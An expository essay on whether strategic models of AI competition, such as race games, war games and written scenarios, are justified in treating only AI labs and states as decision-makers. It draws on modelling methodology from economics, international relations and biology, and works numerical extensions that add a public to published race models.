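# Defenses of modeling AI strategy around labs and states alone

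## What these models contain and whom they leave out

A strategic model of artificial intelligence is a simplified account of how the organisations that build and govern AI might compete, bargain or cooperate as the technology advances. Analysts use such models to study questions like whether two rival countries could agree to slow down, or what a government would do if it learned that one company was far ahead of the rest. In many of these models, only labs and states make decisions. Labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment. A formal model, war game or scenario limited to these two kinds of decision-maker is a lab-and-state model. Such models treat voters, employees, churches and campaign groups as background or leave them out entirely, and people who study AI strategy disagree about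 how much that omission matters.

What a model should include depends partly on its purpose. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote five AI scenarios to show what follows from different assumptions about progress and power, without predicting any one outcome. Similarly, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) says on its *Intelligence Rising* project page that decision-makers use the role-play game to stress-test their assumptions. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027* as a prediction and offers its later scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation.

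These exercises reach people with power. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported a worry that viewing AI development as a race will push developers towards dangerous choices. That worry applies to the whole genre.

### Three forms of model

The formal race game is a small mathematical model. The modeller specifies the players, what each can do and how much each values every possible result, then works out which choices would be stable. Anyone can check the working, which is the model's strength.

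In a war game, people play the roles, and a facilitator or a set of rules decides what happens. Armies have trained officers this way since the Prussians developed the method in the late eighteenth century. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) defend its use for AI partly by citing an experimental result about forecasting. Both experts and novices did badly at forecasting decisions in conflicts when experimenters asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups whose members each took a role and interacted came much closer to what the real parties had decided. This result is a difficulty for anyone who prefers to model only a few actors. If the accuracy comes from people playing against each other, it doesn't extend to a group that nobody plays. The facilitator has to imagine how that group would behave, which seems a lot like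 the method that did badly.

A written scenario is a story about the future with dated events. AI 2027 follows events period by period through the arrival of superhuman AI. To write it, the AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (short war games around a table) and comments from over 100 people. A scenario can introduce a new character in one sentence, and the writer decides whether that character changes anything.

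### Actors, parameters, payoffs and equilibria

An actor, or player, has its own aims and chooses among options. A parameter is a fixed number that influences the actors but makes no choices. A payoff is the value an actor places on an outcome, and an equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain equilibrium with two friends choosing between two coffee shops. They have different favourites, but both would rather sit together than apart. Each friend's payoff is 2 for company at their favourite shop, 1 for company at the other and 0 for drinking alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who moved alone would drop to 0. The shops' closing times are parameters. The example leaves out the barista, which is reasonable unless she can go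 on strike. If she can, an analyst has to decide whether to model her as a third actor or as a small chance that the shop is closed.

Lab-and-state models face the same decision about everyone outside the labs and governments.

### Two states and a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues built their own game around a moratorium, a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains). It belongs to a line of work that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began with a model of teams trading safety for speed. Two states each choose once, to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Loss of control over the AI costs both states C, whichever of them caused it. Two more parameters, the capability gap between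 the states and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, set the odds of winning. Racing improves those odds but brings a 15% risk that the winner's system escapes control, a figure that the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. The expected payoff to state *i* against state *j* is then

EU = P(*i* wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(*i* loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C]

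where s is the chance that the winner stays in control: 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

In one example, two evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with low technological uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale). The formula gives one state these payoffs, first when catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, then when it is four times as bad.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 4 |
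|---|---|---|---|
| pauses | pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| races | pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| pauses | races | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| races | races | 0.28 | −0.18 |

With C = 1, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 0.28 each, when a mutual pause would have given them 0.50. With C = 4, each state does best by matching its rival's choice. As in the coffee-shop game, there are two equilibria, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. For these settings, pausing becomes the best reply to a pause at a C of about 1.6, and above about 8.9 it is better even against a rival that races. Unequal states can also end up in an equilibrium where the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest once the state considers losing control harmful enough.

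The public comes into the argument through C. The authors cite polls, among them one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and an open letter of March 2023 with over 30,000 signatories, as signs that the perceived cost is rising. Inside the model, though, C is a fixed number and the same for both states. Nobody in the game can raise it, and a public that wanted a pause has no move to make. (Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and ran some of the polling. That is a reason for care with the evidence on opinion; the algebra stands on its own.)

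In a footnote, Roussel and colleagues justify modeling only two players by the "immense concentration of computational infrastructure and talent" that superintelligence requires. They acknowledge "nested games" as a limitation. For example, a governing party in the United States seeks re-election every four years, and what wins the election may contradict the country's long-term interest. The additional players they suggest including are other states.

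### Intelligence Rising

At first, the best-documented war game in the field included roles beyond labs and states. Over about two years, Avin and colleagues ran more than 30 free-form sessions with 3 to 70 people each. Players chose their roles, which included governments, firms, advocacy groups, think tanks, academics and the United Nations. Avin and colleagues said that which roles will matter for the future of AI is an open research question. They listed artists, environmentalists, criminals and citizens among the stakeholders, but noted that stakeholders have unequal power.

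The later, structured version of the game reduced the number of roles to eight: the president and defence minister of China, the president and defence secretary of the United States, and the chief executive and head of AI at both Tencent and Alphabet.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games of a later version, which three of its authors facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states and two play technology companies, and each team usually has two or three people. Every turn covers two years. Without knowing what the others have chosen, each team divides its research capacity among projects and commits to at most two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once, using each team's budget and its scores for soft,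 hard and cyber power.

No player represents the public, but the rules represent it indirectly. The United States holds an election every second turn, decided by a dice roll after the facilitator has allowed for things like the economy, foreign interference and unrest over unemployment. A global stability score starts at 7 out of 10 and, in the paper's example, falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn as the harms of new AI products accumulate. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, it may have to pass one check that represents opposition in Congress and another that represents a legal challenge by the company. Research staff are part of a team's "AI talent", a quantity that also covers data and computing power and that players spend much of the game trying to acquire.

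The predecessor game had a single parameter for instability, "world chaos". One early session shows how much such parameters can leave the facilitator to decide about a population. Three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The closing description of 2035 put unemployment at 17.1% and had people mostly content, thanks to social services such as a universal basic income, though no player had any say in whether people were content.

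Gruetzemacher and colleagues address the narrow cast of actors in a footnote. They write that when the game was free-form, actors who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few actions available and tended not to affect the outcome much. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether such actors matter, and it comes from people who had watched a great many games. The evidence is still thin. Players could attempt anything they liked, so the limits on what a campaign group could achieve came largely from the facilitator's picture of the world. Avin and colleagues had also written in 2020, much closer to the events, that the free-form format made patterns hard to identify. In the same footnote, Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that additional stakeholders matter and recommend a full-scale war game with many more of them where possible.

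The role of elections in the games fits poorly with that footnote. AI became the deciding issue in a presidential election in only a few games, near the end, which the authors read as a sign that populations adapt slowly. This is weak evidence about voters, since none took part and the dice and the facilitator determined the results. Yet even without a player representing the public, elections were among the strongest recurring influences on play. American teams spent whole turns trying to win them, and a change of party could wreck agreements with other states.

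The authors also say that running the game changed their view of the actors in it. They came to think that supplying information and lobbying are not enough, and that the most important task may be to find the "key influences" on powerful governments and developers. They do not say who those influences are, but the public and employees could well be among them.

Some of the limits they list also concern who is represented. Only big firms are playable, and start-ups enter as sudden shocks, even though small start-ups were producing many of the best systems. Participants tended to be young, educated, affluent, and from Europe or North America. The three facilitators were similar in age, gender and affiliation, and had helped design the game before writing the paper about it.

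### Narrower and wider casts

Some exercises have even fewer kinds of player. In Day After AGI, a series run by the American research institute RAND, every participant plays a member of the committee of senior officials that advises the President on national security, so no one plays a lab. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers six runs of one scenario in that format, each ending in a recommendation to the President. The format is a natural choice for studying what those officials would advise.

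The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise includes roles besides labs and states. The group's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which the group had by then run over 30 times. It opens in April 2027 of the group's scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan sometimes gets invaded, and a few runs escalate to a world war. In one run, the AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI itself, whose starting values were determined by dice. He sat across from the players acting as the US President and his chief of staff, and beside a player representing "the AI safety ecosystem, but embodied in a single person".

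This is not strictly a lab-and-state model, because the AI and the safety community also make choices. But the only part of civil society it includes is the safety community, a small and unusual group of people who already work on AI risk. A union or a residents' association would want different things from this group.

Ordinary people have a smaller role in the written scenario. In the AI Futures Project's account of late 2026, many people fear for their jobs and 10,000 protest in Washington. In the next sentence, the Department of Defense quietly expands its contracts with the leading company. AI 2040 also centers on the governments of the United States and China. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without their decisive action.

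### Publics, workers and civil society

The groups missing from these models hold quite different powers, so a modeller would have to add them in different places rather than as a single actor called "the public".

Publics are people acting as voters, residents, consumers or protesters. They can vote a government out at scheduled elections. Where a data centre needs local consent, residents can also refuse the site at any time. This consent requirement is a veto point, a step in a decision process where someone can stop or delay the outcome. A planning fight takes perhaps a few hundred people, compared with millions for a national election. In *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, GZERO Media predicted that those elections would be the first American ones in which AI became an everyday concern for voters.

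Workers can withhold their labour without first winning majority support. How much this hurts an employer depends on how soon it can replace them, so a handful of researchers at a lab may have more leverage over frontier AI than a much larger number of office staff whose jobs it threatens. Electricians who wire data centres are in a different position from both groups.

Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, churches, campaign groups and professional bodies. They can sue, which takes one plaintiff with a case that a court will hear. They can also turn scattered opinion into votes, objections or a boycott. Civil society overlaps with voters and workers, since one person may be a voter, an engineer and a member of a campaign group, and a union organises workers' power.

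Intelligence Rising represents voters with a dice roll and counts research staff as part of a stock of talent. Campaign groups appeared only in the earlier, free-form games. Defenders of the lab-and-state model give five arguments for not giving such groups moves of their own.

- Parsimony, the preference for a model with as few actors and assumptions as its question allows, favours labs and states alone if adding anyone else would complicate the model without changing its answer.
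- Frontier AI has low salience, meaning that people rank it below other issues whatever they think of it, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, which expects this to change by 2028, calls AI policy a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election.
- The key decisions may come within weeks or months, too fast for elections, lawsuits or campaigns to affect them.
- A few companies control most of the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models) and a few governments have authority over those companies, so nobody else can build frontier AI or stop it.
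- States already stand in for their publics, an argument that the other four often lean on, so a model that includes governments includes what their citizens want.

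## Parsimony and when a model may leave an actor out

Every model is simpler than the world, so simplicity alone is no objection to a lab-and-state model. The disagreement is about whether leaving out other actors changes the model's conclusions. Economists, political scientists and biologists had much the same argument about their own models decades earlier, and most of the reasoning in the parsimony defence comes from them.

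### Friedman on unrealistic assumptions

Critics of mid-century economics complained that it assumed businessmen tirelessly calculated profit, which they plainly didn't. Milton Friedman replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that this was largely beside the point. A good theory explains much by little, so it has to leave out nearly everything, and the only way to tell whether it leaves out the wrong things is to compare its predictions with what happens. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would include even the colour of each trader's eyes. Friedman argued that we can't justify leaving out eye colour rather than costs by looking at traders, only by showing that including costs improves the predictions and including eye colour doesn't.

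Friedman's cigarette example is the most useful one for AI strategy. He would treat cigarette manufacturers as perfect competitors, meaning firms that sell an identical product and cannot influence its price, to predict how a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect shop prices. The same assumption gives the wrong answer about price controls in the Second World War. Costs must have risen while the legal price did not, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes. The manufacturers made substantially more, presumably because each wanted to protect its brand and market share. "Everything depends on the problem", Friedman wrote. His reasoning can justify modeling only labs and states for a particular question, but not in general.

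Friedman's essay is hard to use as an authority because, as Mäki argues in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, its ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients can support several different positions. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, blames a failure to separate three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is that some factor hardly affects the result. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies, and a heuristic assumption simplifies the argument while the theorist develops it. A modeller who leaves out voters could mean that voters have almost no effect on frontier AI, that the model covers only periods when they have no effect, or that they will be added once the simpler game is clear. Polls and election results bear on the first claim. For the second, the modeller needs some way to tell when the period has ended.

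### Waltz on states

Kenneth Waltz's 1979 book *Theory of International Politics* is the nearest precedent for a model whose players are states. Waltz treated each state as a single actor that wants to survive, and used the pressures between states to explain why states in similar positions behave alike despite their internal differences.

He is a less convenient ally than defenders of small models might hope. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), he wrote that the test of a theory is its explanatory power and not its parsimony. He thought that his theory could explain a state's behaviour only when outside pressures dominate its internal disposition, "which seldom happens". Otherwise, an analyst needs a theory of domestic politics as well. (Two-level games, in which a leader bargains at home and abroad at once, are one attempt to join the two.)

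Waltz gave defenders one good argument. He wrote that a theory is not a collection of variables, so anyone who wants to add a missing factor has to show how it fits into a coherent whole. Jackson writes in *Analyticism* that almost all of the debate about Waltz's 1979 book has consisted of attempts to supplement it, for instance with domestic politics, to predict what particular states would do. Jackson thinks this misunderstands the book's purpose.

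Waltz also distinguished a theory, which contains little, from an analysis, which contains much. The moratorium game of Roussel and colleagues is close to a theory. *AI 2027* is a prediction about particular countries and companies, so by Waltz's reasoning it should include whatever facts about domestic politics and the inside of each lab affect the outcome. Frontier AI is a market with only a few firms, the kind on which Waltz partly modelled his theory. He noted that economists can't deduce what a firm in such a market will do from the market alone; they need a theory of the firm.

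John Mearsheimer, another theorist of great-power rivalry, doubted that Waltz could separate outcomes from behaviour. He argued in *Reckless States and Realism* that international outcomes depend largely on what the great powers do, so a theory that can't predict their behaviour can hardly predict the results. This problem is worse for AI, where the outcome depends on perhaps two governments and a handful of companies, too few for an error about one of them to average out.

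### Levins on what a modeller gives up

The biologist Richard Levins had a more practical reason for simplicity. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he imagined that a faithful model of an ecosystem would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations. Some of its hundreds of parameters would each take a lifetime to measure, computers of the time couldn't solve the equations, and the solution would mean nothing to anyone. Modellers would like to be general, realistic and precise, but Levins thought they had to sacrifice something. Many fishery biologists sacrificed generality and made precise predictions about one situation. Physicists who moved into biology tended to sacrifice realism. They wrote general equations with exact solutions and hoped the errors would cancel out. Levins preferred to sacrifice precision and predict only directions, such as whether a species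 in an uncertain environment would come to use a broader or narrower range of habitats.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that these properties sometimes can't vary independently, and that in those cases no trade-off is necessary. Odenbaugh defends Levins's thesis by arguing that it concerns how models are built in practice, not just their formal properties. Levins replied that he had never meant his three strategies to be a complete list.

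Roussel and colleagues sacrificed realism, since their formula applies to any two states and does not describe the United States or China in any detail. *AI 2027* sacrifices generality by following one possible future, with dates. Leaving out an actor does more damage to a scenario like *AI 2027*, because readers go to it for realism.

### Overfitting

Keeping models small also helps avoid what statisticians call overfitting. Past cases mix lasting patterns with accidents. Each adjustable number allows a closer fit to the known cases, but after a certain point the closer fit comes from matching accidents that won't recur, and the model gets worse at predicting new cases.

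The number of adjustable numbers in a game grows quickly as actors are added. If each of *n* actors has two options, there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and each actor needs a payoff for every outcome, which makes *n* × 2ⁿ payoffs. That is 8 for two actors, 24 for three and 160 for five. Roussel and colleagues need only five adjustable numbers because they derive every payoff from a formula. Adding a public would require a separate formula for its payoffs, and its aims are much harder to write down than a state's wish to win a race.

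AI strategy offers very few cases for estimating the public's influence. No two states have faced a decision about halting superintelligence, so analysts rely on looser parallels from other technologies. Suppose a modeller has six past cases in which a government either did or didn't restrain a new technology, and searches for a yes-or-no fact about the public that matches the outcome each time. An irrelevant fact that is as likely to be yes as no has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six. If the modeller tries 64 such facts, all independent of each other, the chance of at least one perfect match is a little under two-thirds. A theory of public influence based on such a match would seem persuasive even though the match is no evidence for it.

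Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), suggest that fitting a model to known cases is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. The usual safeguard is to hold some cases back and test the model on them, but with six cases there are few to spare.

The record of forecasting appears to favour simplicity by a wide margin. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers, and complex methods increased forecast error by 27% on average in the 25 papers with quantitative results. But Green and Armstrong define a simple method as one that decision-makers can easily understand, so a simple method can still have many variables. An article in Wharton Magazine describes an index for forecasting presidential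 elections that gave equal weight to all 27 variables from nine existing models. Its error was 48% lower than the typical model's. Because the weights were fixed as equal, the forecaster could not overfit them. A crude model of the public, like the dice roll for American elections in *Intelligence Rising*, could therefore be better than either an elaborate one or none.

Leaving an actor out of a model amounts to estimating its effect as zero. If the true effect is *b* and the modeller's best estimate typically misses by *s*, omission produces a squared error of *b*² and inclusion one of about *s*², so omission is better only when *b* is smaller than *s*. Suppose public pressure lowers the chance of a government approving some project by 3 percentage points, and estimates of this effect are typically wrong by 10 points. Ignoring the public is then better, with a squared error of 9 against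 100. If the true effect is 20 points, including even this poor estimate is better, with a squared error of 100 against 400. The modeller doesn't know *b* and can only consider a plausible range for it, but the calculation still shows that concern about overfitting can justify omitting a poorly understood influence only if that influence is weak.

Strictly speaking, overfitting is a fault of models fitted to data, and people who write war games and scenarios mostly choose their assumptions by judgement. An extra actor creates a similar problem by giving them more freedom to reach whatever ending they had in mind. Leaving the public out doesn't solve this, because the writer or facilitator still has to decide how people react.

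### Three conditions for leaving an actor out

These arguments can be combined into a test. For a given question, a modeller may leave an actor out if at least one of three conditions holds.

- **Negligible effect:** nothing that the actor might plausibly do would noticeably change the answer.
- **Constant effect:** the actor's influence is the same whatever the labs and states choose, so a parameter can represent it.
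- **Indirect effect:** the actor's influence works wholly through an actor already in the model, whose aims or options reflect it.

Let the outcome be Y = f(L, S, P), where L, S and P are the choices of labs, states and the public. The public's effect is negligible if f barely changes with P, and constant if P is the same for every L and S. It is indirect if Y = f(L, S) and P affects Y only by influencing states' choice of S.

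Whether an effect is negligible depends on what the modeller wants to find out, and a small addition to a model can reverse its result. Levins gives the example of a standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where *x* is the population, *r* is how fast the species can multiply and *K* is how many the environment can support. Biologists had derived from it that fast-multiplying species have smaller average populations. Levins pointed out that this result can reverse if predators remove a share *p* of the population, which adds the term −px. In a steady environment, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, that is 500 animals when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5, so the faster-multiplying species has the larger population. Levins also warned that general models omit factors that have large effects in rare cases, and a general strike over AI would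 be such a factor.

A model can treat an actor's effect as constant even if it varies somewhat. Early geneticists assumed an unchanging environment, though they knew environments change. Levins thought this was fair because they wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution at all. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, the result lies between the results for those two constants. An effect can't be treated as constant if the actor responds to the players, for example if a public grows more hostile as labs build more, because its influence is then endogenous. Even a constant effect still has to appear in the model. The predators in Levins's example are only a fixed number, but omitting that number gave the wrong answer.

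The indirect condition resembles what Levins called a sufficient parameter. Models in population genetics include the interactions among an organism's genes only as part of its "fitness". Similarly, a state's aims might reflect everything its citizens can do about AI. This fails if citizens have another route, such as suing a lab directly, or if the modeller holds the state's aims fixed while citizens are changing them. Even when the condition holds, the summary loses information, because nobody can work backwards from it to its causes. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, C is the cost of losing control of AI. A high C could reflect fear of extinction or fear for national security, and these two fears might lead a government to quite different policies.

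### Two questions that need different casts

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether two labs in the same country will cut safety work when neither is ahead. Each lab weighs a better chance of winning against a greater risk of an accident. The public matters mainly because an accident could lead to lost customers, lawsuits and stricter rules. These losses would probably be similar for either lab, and neither lab's decision this month does much to change how people would react to a disaster. The constant-effect condition roughly holds, so the analyst can use one number for the losses from an accident and check the answer at high and low values. A two-actor model is adequate here, but it would not be if customers or staff were likely to leave whichever lab cut safety first, since their behaviour would then depend on the labs' choices.

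Now suppose the question is how much computing capacity a country will have in 2030. Labs and their partners propose data centres and the national government encourages them, but residents may be able to persuade a local authority to refuse a site. In an invented example, companies propose 100 data centres of equal size and 10% are refused, leaving 90. If the refusal rate stays constant, 200 proposals yield 180 data centres. If the rate rises in proportion to the number of proposals, as opponents organise and learn from each other, 200 proposals yield only 160. Beyond 500, each further proposal would reduce the total, though that stretches the assumption a long way. If the rate does rise with proposals, a model that fixes it at today's level will overestimate capacity.

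The indirect condition doesn't justify the two-actor model either, unless the modeller splits the state into national and local governments with different aims. Residents' effect could still be negligible. If a rejected project moves to the next county and opens a few months late, national capacity in 2030 hardly changes, though the location of the data centres does. Only evidence about what happens to rejected projects can settle this. The question also depends on chip manufacturers and electricity companies, which may limit capacity more than residents do and which a strict lab-and-state model also leaves out.

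### Objections and the modeller's replies

Parsimony is a reason to model few actors, but it doesn't determine which ones. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman contains only teams, and the game of Roussel and colleagues contains only states. Both are simpler than a model with labs and states together. A model of one lab and its engineers would also have two actors. Modellers choose labs and states because they believe these can decide the outcome, and that belief needs its own evidence. A defender can accept all of this and say that parsimony counts against every added actor, while other arguments determine which ones should be included anyway. That seems right, but it means that parsimony alone can't justify modelling only labs and states.

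A second worry is that the choice of actors reflects who writes the models and for whom. Peter Taylor's essay on Levins, *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, argues that scientists choose their problems and categories partly to represent their subject and partly to secure the support of colleagues and institutions. People who model AI strategy often hope to influence officials or lab executives, and a model whose actors are officials and lab executives suits that audience. The modeller can fairly reply that this choice of actors may be correct as well as convenient.

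Levins recommended building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results on which they agree, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". This is a better remedy than arguing about motives, but the models have to be independent. If a dozen models all leave out the public, their agreement is no evidence that the public doesn't matter, because they share the simplification in dispute. Some of the models would have to include the public.

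The most serious objection is that Friedman excused unrealistic assumptions only if someone checks the predictions, and a model of a moratorium on superintelligence might be checked only once, too late to be of use. Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, held that the ultimate criterion of a good theory is explanation, not prediction, which may satisfy a scholar but is little help to an official deciding whether to propose a pause. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's answer to Friedman, one of three covered by bcmullins in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, is more useful to this official. Hausman compared a theory to a used car. A test drive is good evidence about similar roads, but a buyer who plans to drive somewhere very different should also look under the bonnet. A model's assumptions matter most when people use it to guide action in new circumstances, and the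 arrival of superintelligence would be an extreme case.

Modellers can partly answer this objection by testing their models against past events. Friedman counted claims about the past as predictions, provided that the theorist hadn't already seen the evidence. A race model in which labs trade safety for speed implies that they spend less time testing their systems when a rival catches up, and modellers could check this against the release histories of existing AI systems. If the prediction held, it would support using the model for ordinary competition between labs, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether two governments could keep to a moratorium.

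Modellers can also demand more of their critics. Friedman thought criticism of assumptions largely irrelevant unless the critic could show that a different theory predicted better over as wide a range of phenomena. By this standard, a critic who objects that a war game leaves out trade unions has to add one, give it plausible aims and options, and show that the conclusion changes. This demand is fair, but Friedman's standard compares predictive records, and an untested lab-and-state model doesn't have one. Until it does, its author should state which condition covers each group left out, and the critic should still show that the conclusion changes. The critic can do that without a full theory of public opinion, just as Levins reversed the result about breeding rates by adding only one term.

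## Adding a public to a race model, with numbers

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is a good one to try adding a public to, because it has few parameters and a one-line solution.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

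A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where *e* stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When μ is large, the capability gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by cutting corners.

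In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same level of safety and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

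- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings a gain of *se*. The total gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne)

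if that is below 1, and s = 1 otherwise. This matches the solution in the paper. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.50 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.20 and the risk rises to 80%. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it has less to lose from being reckless.

Information about capabilities raises the risk in this model. With two teams and the same parameters, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if every team knows everyone's. This complicates adding journalists or whistleblowers, because a report that revealed how close the race was could raise the risk, even if a report about poor safety lowered it.

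### A public that can take the prize away

The following extension is an invented illustration, not taken from a published paper. Suppose a public of voters, customers and litigants can punish a winner that cut corners, even if no disaster happened. A winner that escapes disaster loses its prize with probability q(1 − s), where *q* measures how strongly the public reacts, so a perfectly safe winner (s = 1) always keeps the prize.

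Winning is now worth s(1 − q(1 − s)) instead of *s*. Take two teams again, with μ = 1 and e = 1, so that losing is worth nothing. If a team lowers its safety by ε, it gains ε times the value of winning. It loses half of ε times the rate at which that value rises with safety, which is 1 − q + 2qs. Setting the two equal gives

qs² + (1 − 2q)s − (1 − q)/2 = 0

With q = 0, this returns the original answer of 0.50. Other values give the following results, with percentages rounded.

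| Strength of reaction, q | Safety, s | Disaster | Public takes the prize | Winner keeps the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 47% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 29% | 10% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 5% | 4% | 90% |

A weak public hardly matters, so a modeller could reasonably ignore it. But at q = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 29%, even though the public takes the prize in only about one race in ten, because the teams become more careful in advance. Someone who judged the public's influence by counting successful backlashes could easily conclude that it was negligible.

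Roussel and colleagues cite the Armstrong model as a reason to expect that extra players would make a moratorium rational less often. That is plausible if the extra players race, but in this illustration, adding an outsider that doesn't race makes a moratorium rational more often.

A defender of small models can accept all of this. As long as *q* is fixed, the public meets the constant-effect condition for leaving an actor out, so the model can still include only the teams as players.

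The defence fails if labs can change *q*. Suppose each lab can secretly cut its own *q* from 0.5 to 0.1 by hiding its safety failures. Winning is then worth more to that lab at any level of safety below 1, whatever its rival does. If only one lab hides its failures, its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.35. If both do, each gets 0.25 and the risk of disaster goes from 29% to 47%. Both will do it as long as hiding costs less than about 4% of the prize. A modeller who measured *q* at 0.5 and left it there would therefore underestimate the risk by 18 percentage points. Lobbying could have a similar effect, although a rival is more likely to notice it and respond. (Both labs would be better off if neither could hide anything, so they have some reason to support disclosure rules that bind them equally.)

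Even this doesn't quite make the public a player, because a modeller could write a rule for how *q* falls as labs spend more on secrecy or lobbying, and the labs would still make all the choices. The public needs its own moves once it can respond to what the labs do, for instance if campaigners investigate harder because they suspect a cover-up.

Two assumptions favour the public here. The first is that the public pushes towards safety. If nationalist feeling instead raised the enmity between two teams from 0.6 to 1, the risk under the original formula would rise from 17% to 50%. The second is that someone can still take the prize away after the race. If the winning AI is powerful enough for its owner to ignore courts and customers, *q* is close to zero and leaving the public out does not make the original model less accurate.

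### The chance of being found out

Published race games have included something like *q* for years. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better instead of working out the best strategy. The race lasts a set number of rounds. Safe developers pay a cost each round, while unsafe ones pay nothing and move faster. Developers share the sales from each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Unsafe developers risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

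They also risk being found out, in which case their products "won't be used" and they earn nothing for the round. Han and colleagues describe this as a simple form of regulation, but it depends on customers refusing to buy, and the game includes those customers only as a parameter.

How much this probability matters depends on the length of the race. In the main examples, safety costs 1 per round, the market is worth 4 per round, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is 10,000. Over 100 rounds the prize averages 100 per round, far more than the sales. Over a million rounds it averages 0.01, and sales make up almost all of the payoff.

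In the short race, safe behaviour spreads only if the chance of a setback exceeds about 0.78, although developers would be better off if everyone were safe once that chance exceeds about 0.33. Neither threshold includes the chance of being found out, because Han and colleagues derived both for races in which the prize outweighs the sales. With that chance put back into their payoffs, even certain exposure in every round lowers the first threshold only to 0.76. Exposure matters much more in the long race. Under the same payoffs, if nobody is ever found out, always playing safe beats never playing safe only when the chance of a setback exceeds about 0.64. If the chance of exposure is above about 0.49, always playing safe does better whatever the chance of a setback.

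Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version in which an exposed developer loses its sales in later rounds too, and the results for the short race stayed the same. How strongly this supports leaving the public out of a short race depends on what the public can take. In their game, an exposed developer loses its sales but never its prize, whereas in the illustration above the public takes the prize itself. A boycott is closer to their game, while a court order or a law that stopped a lab from using its new system would be closer to the illustration.

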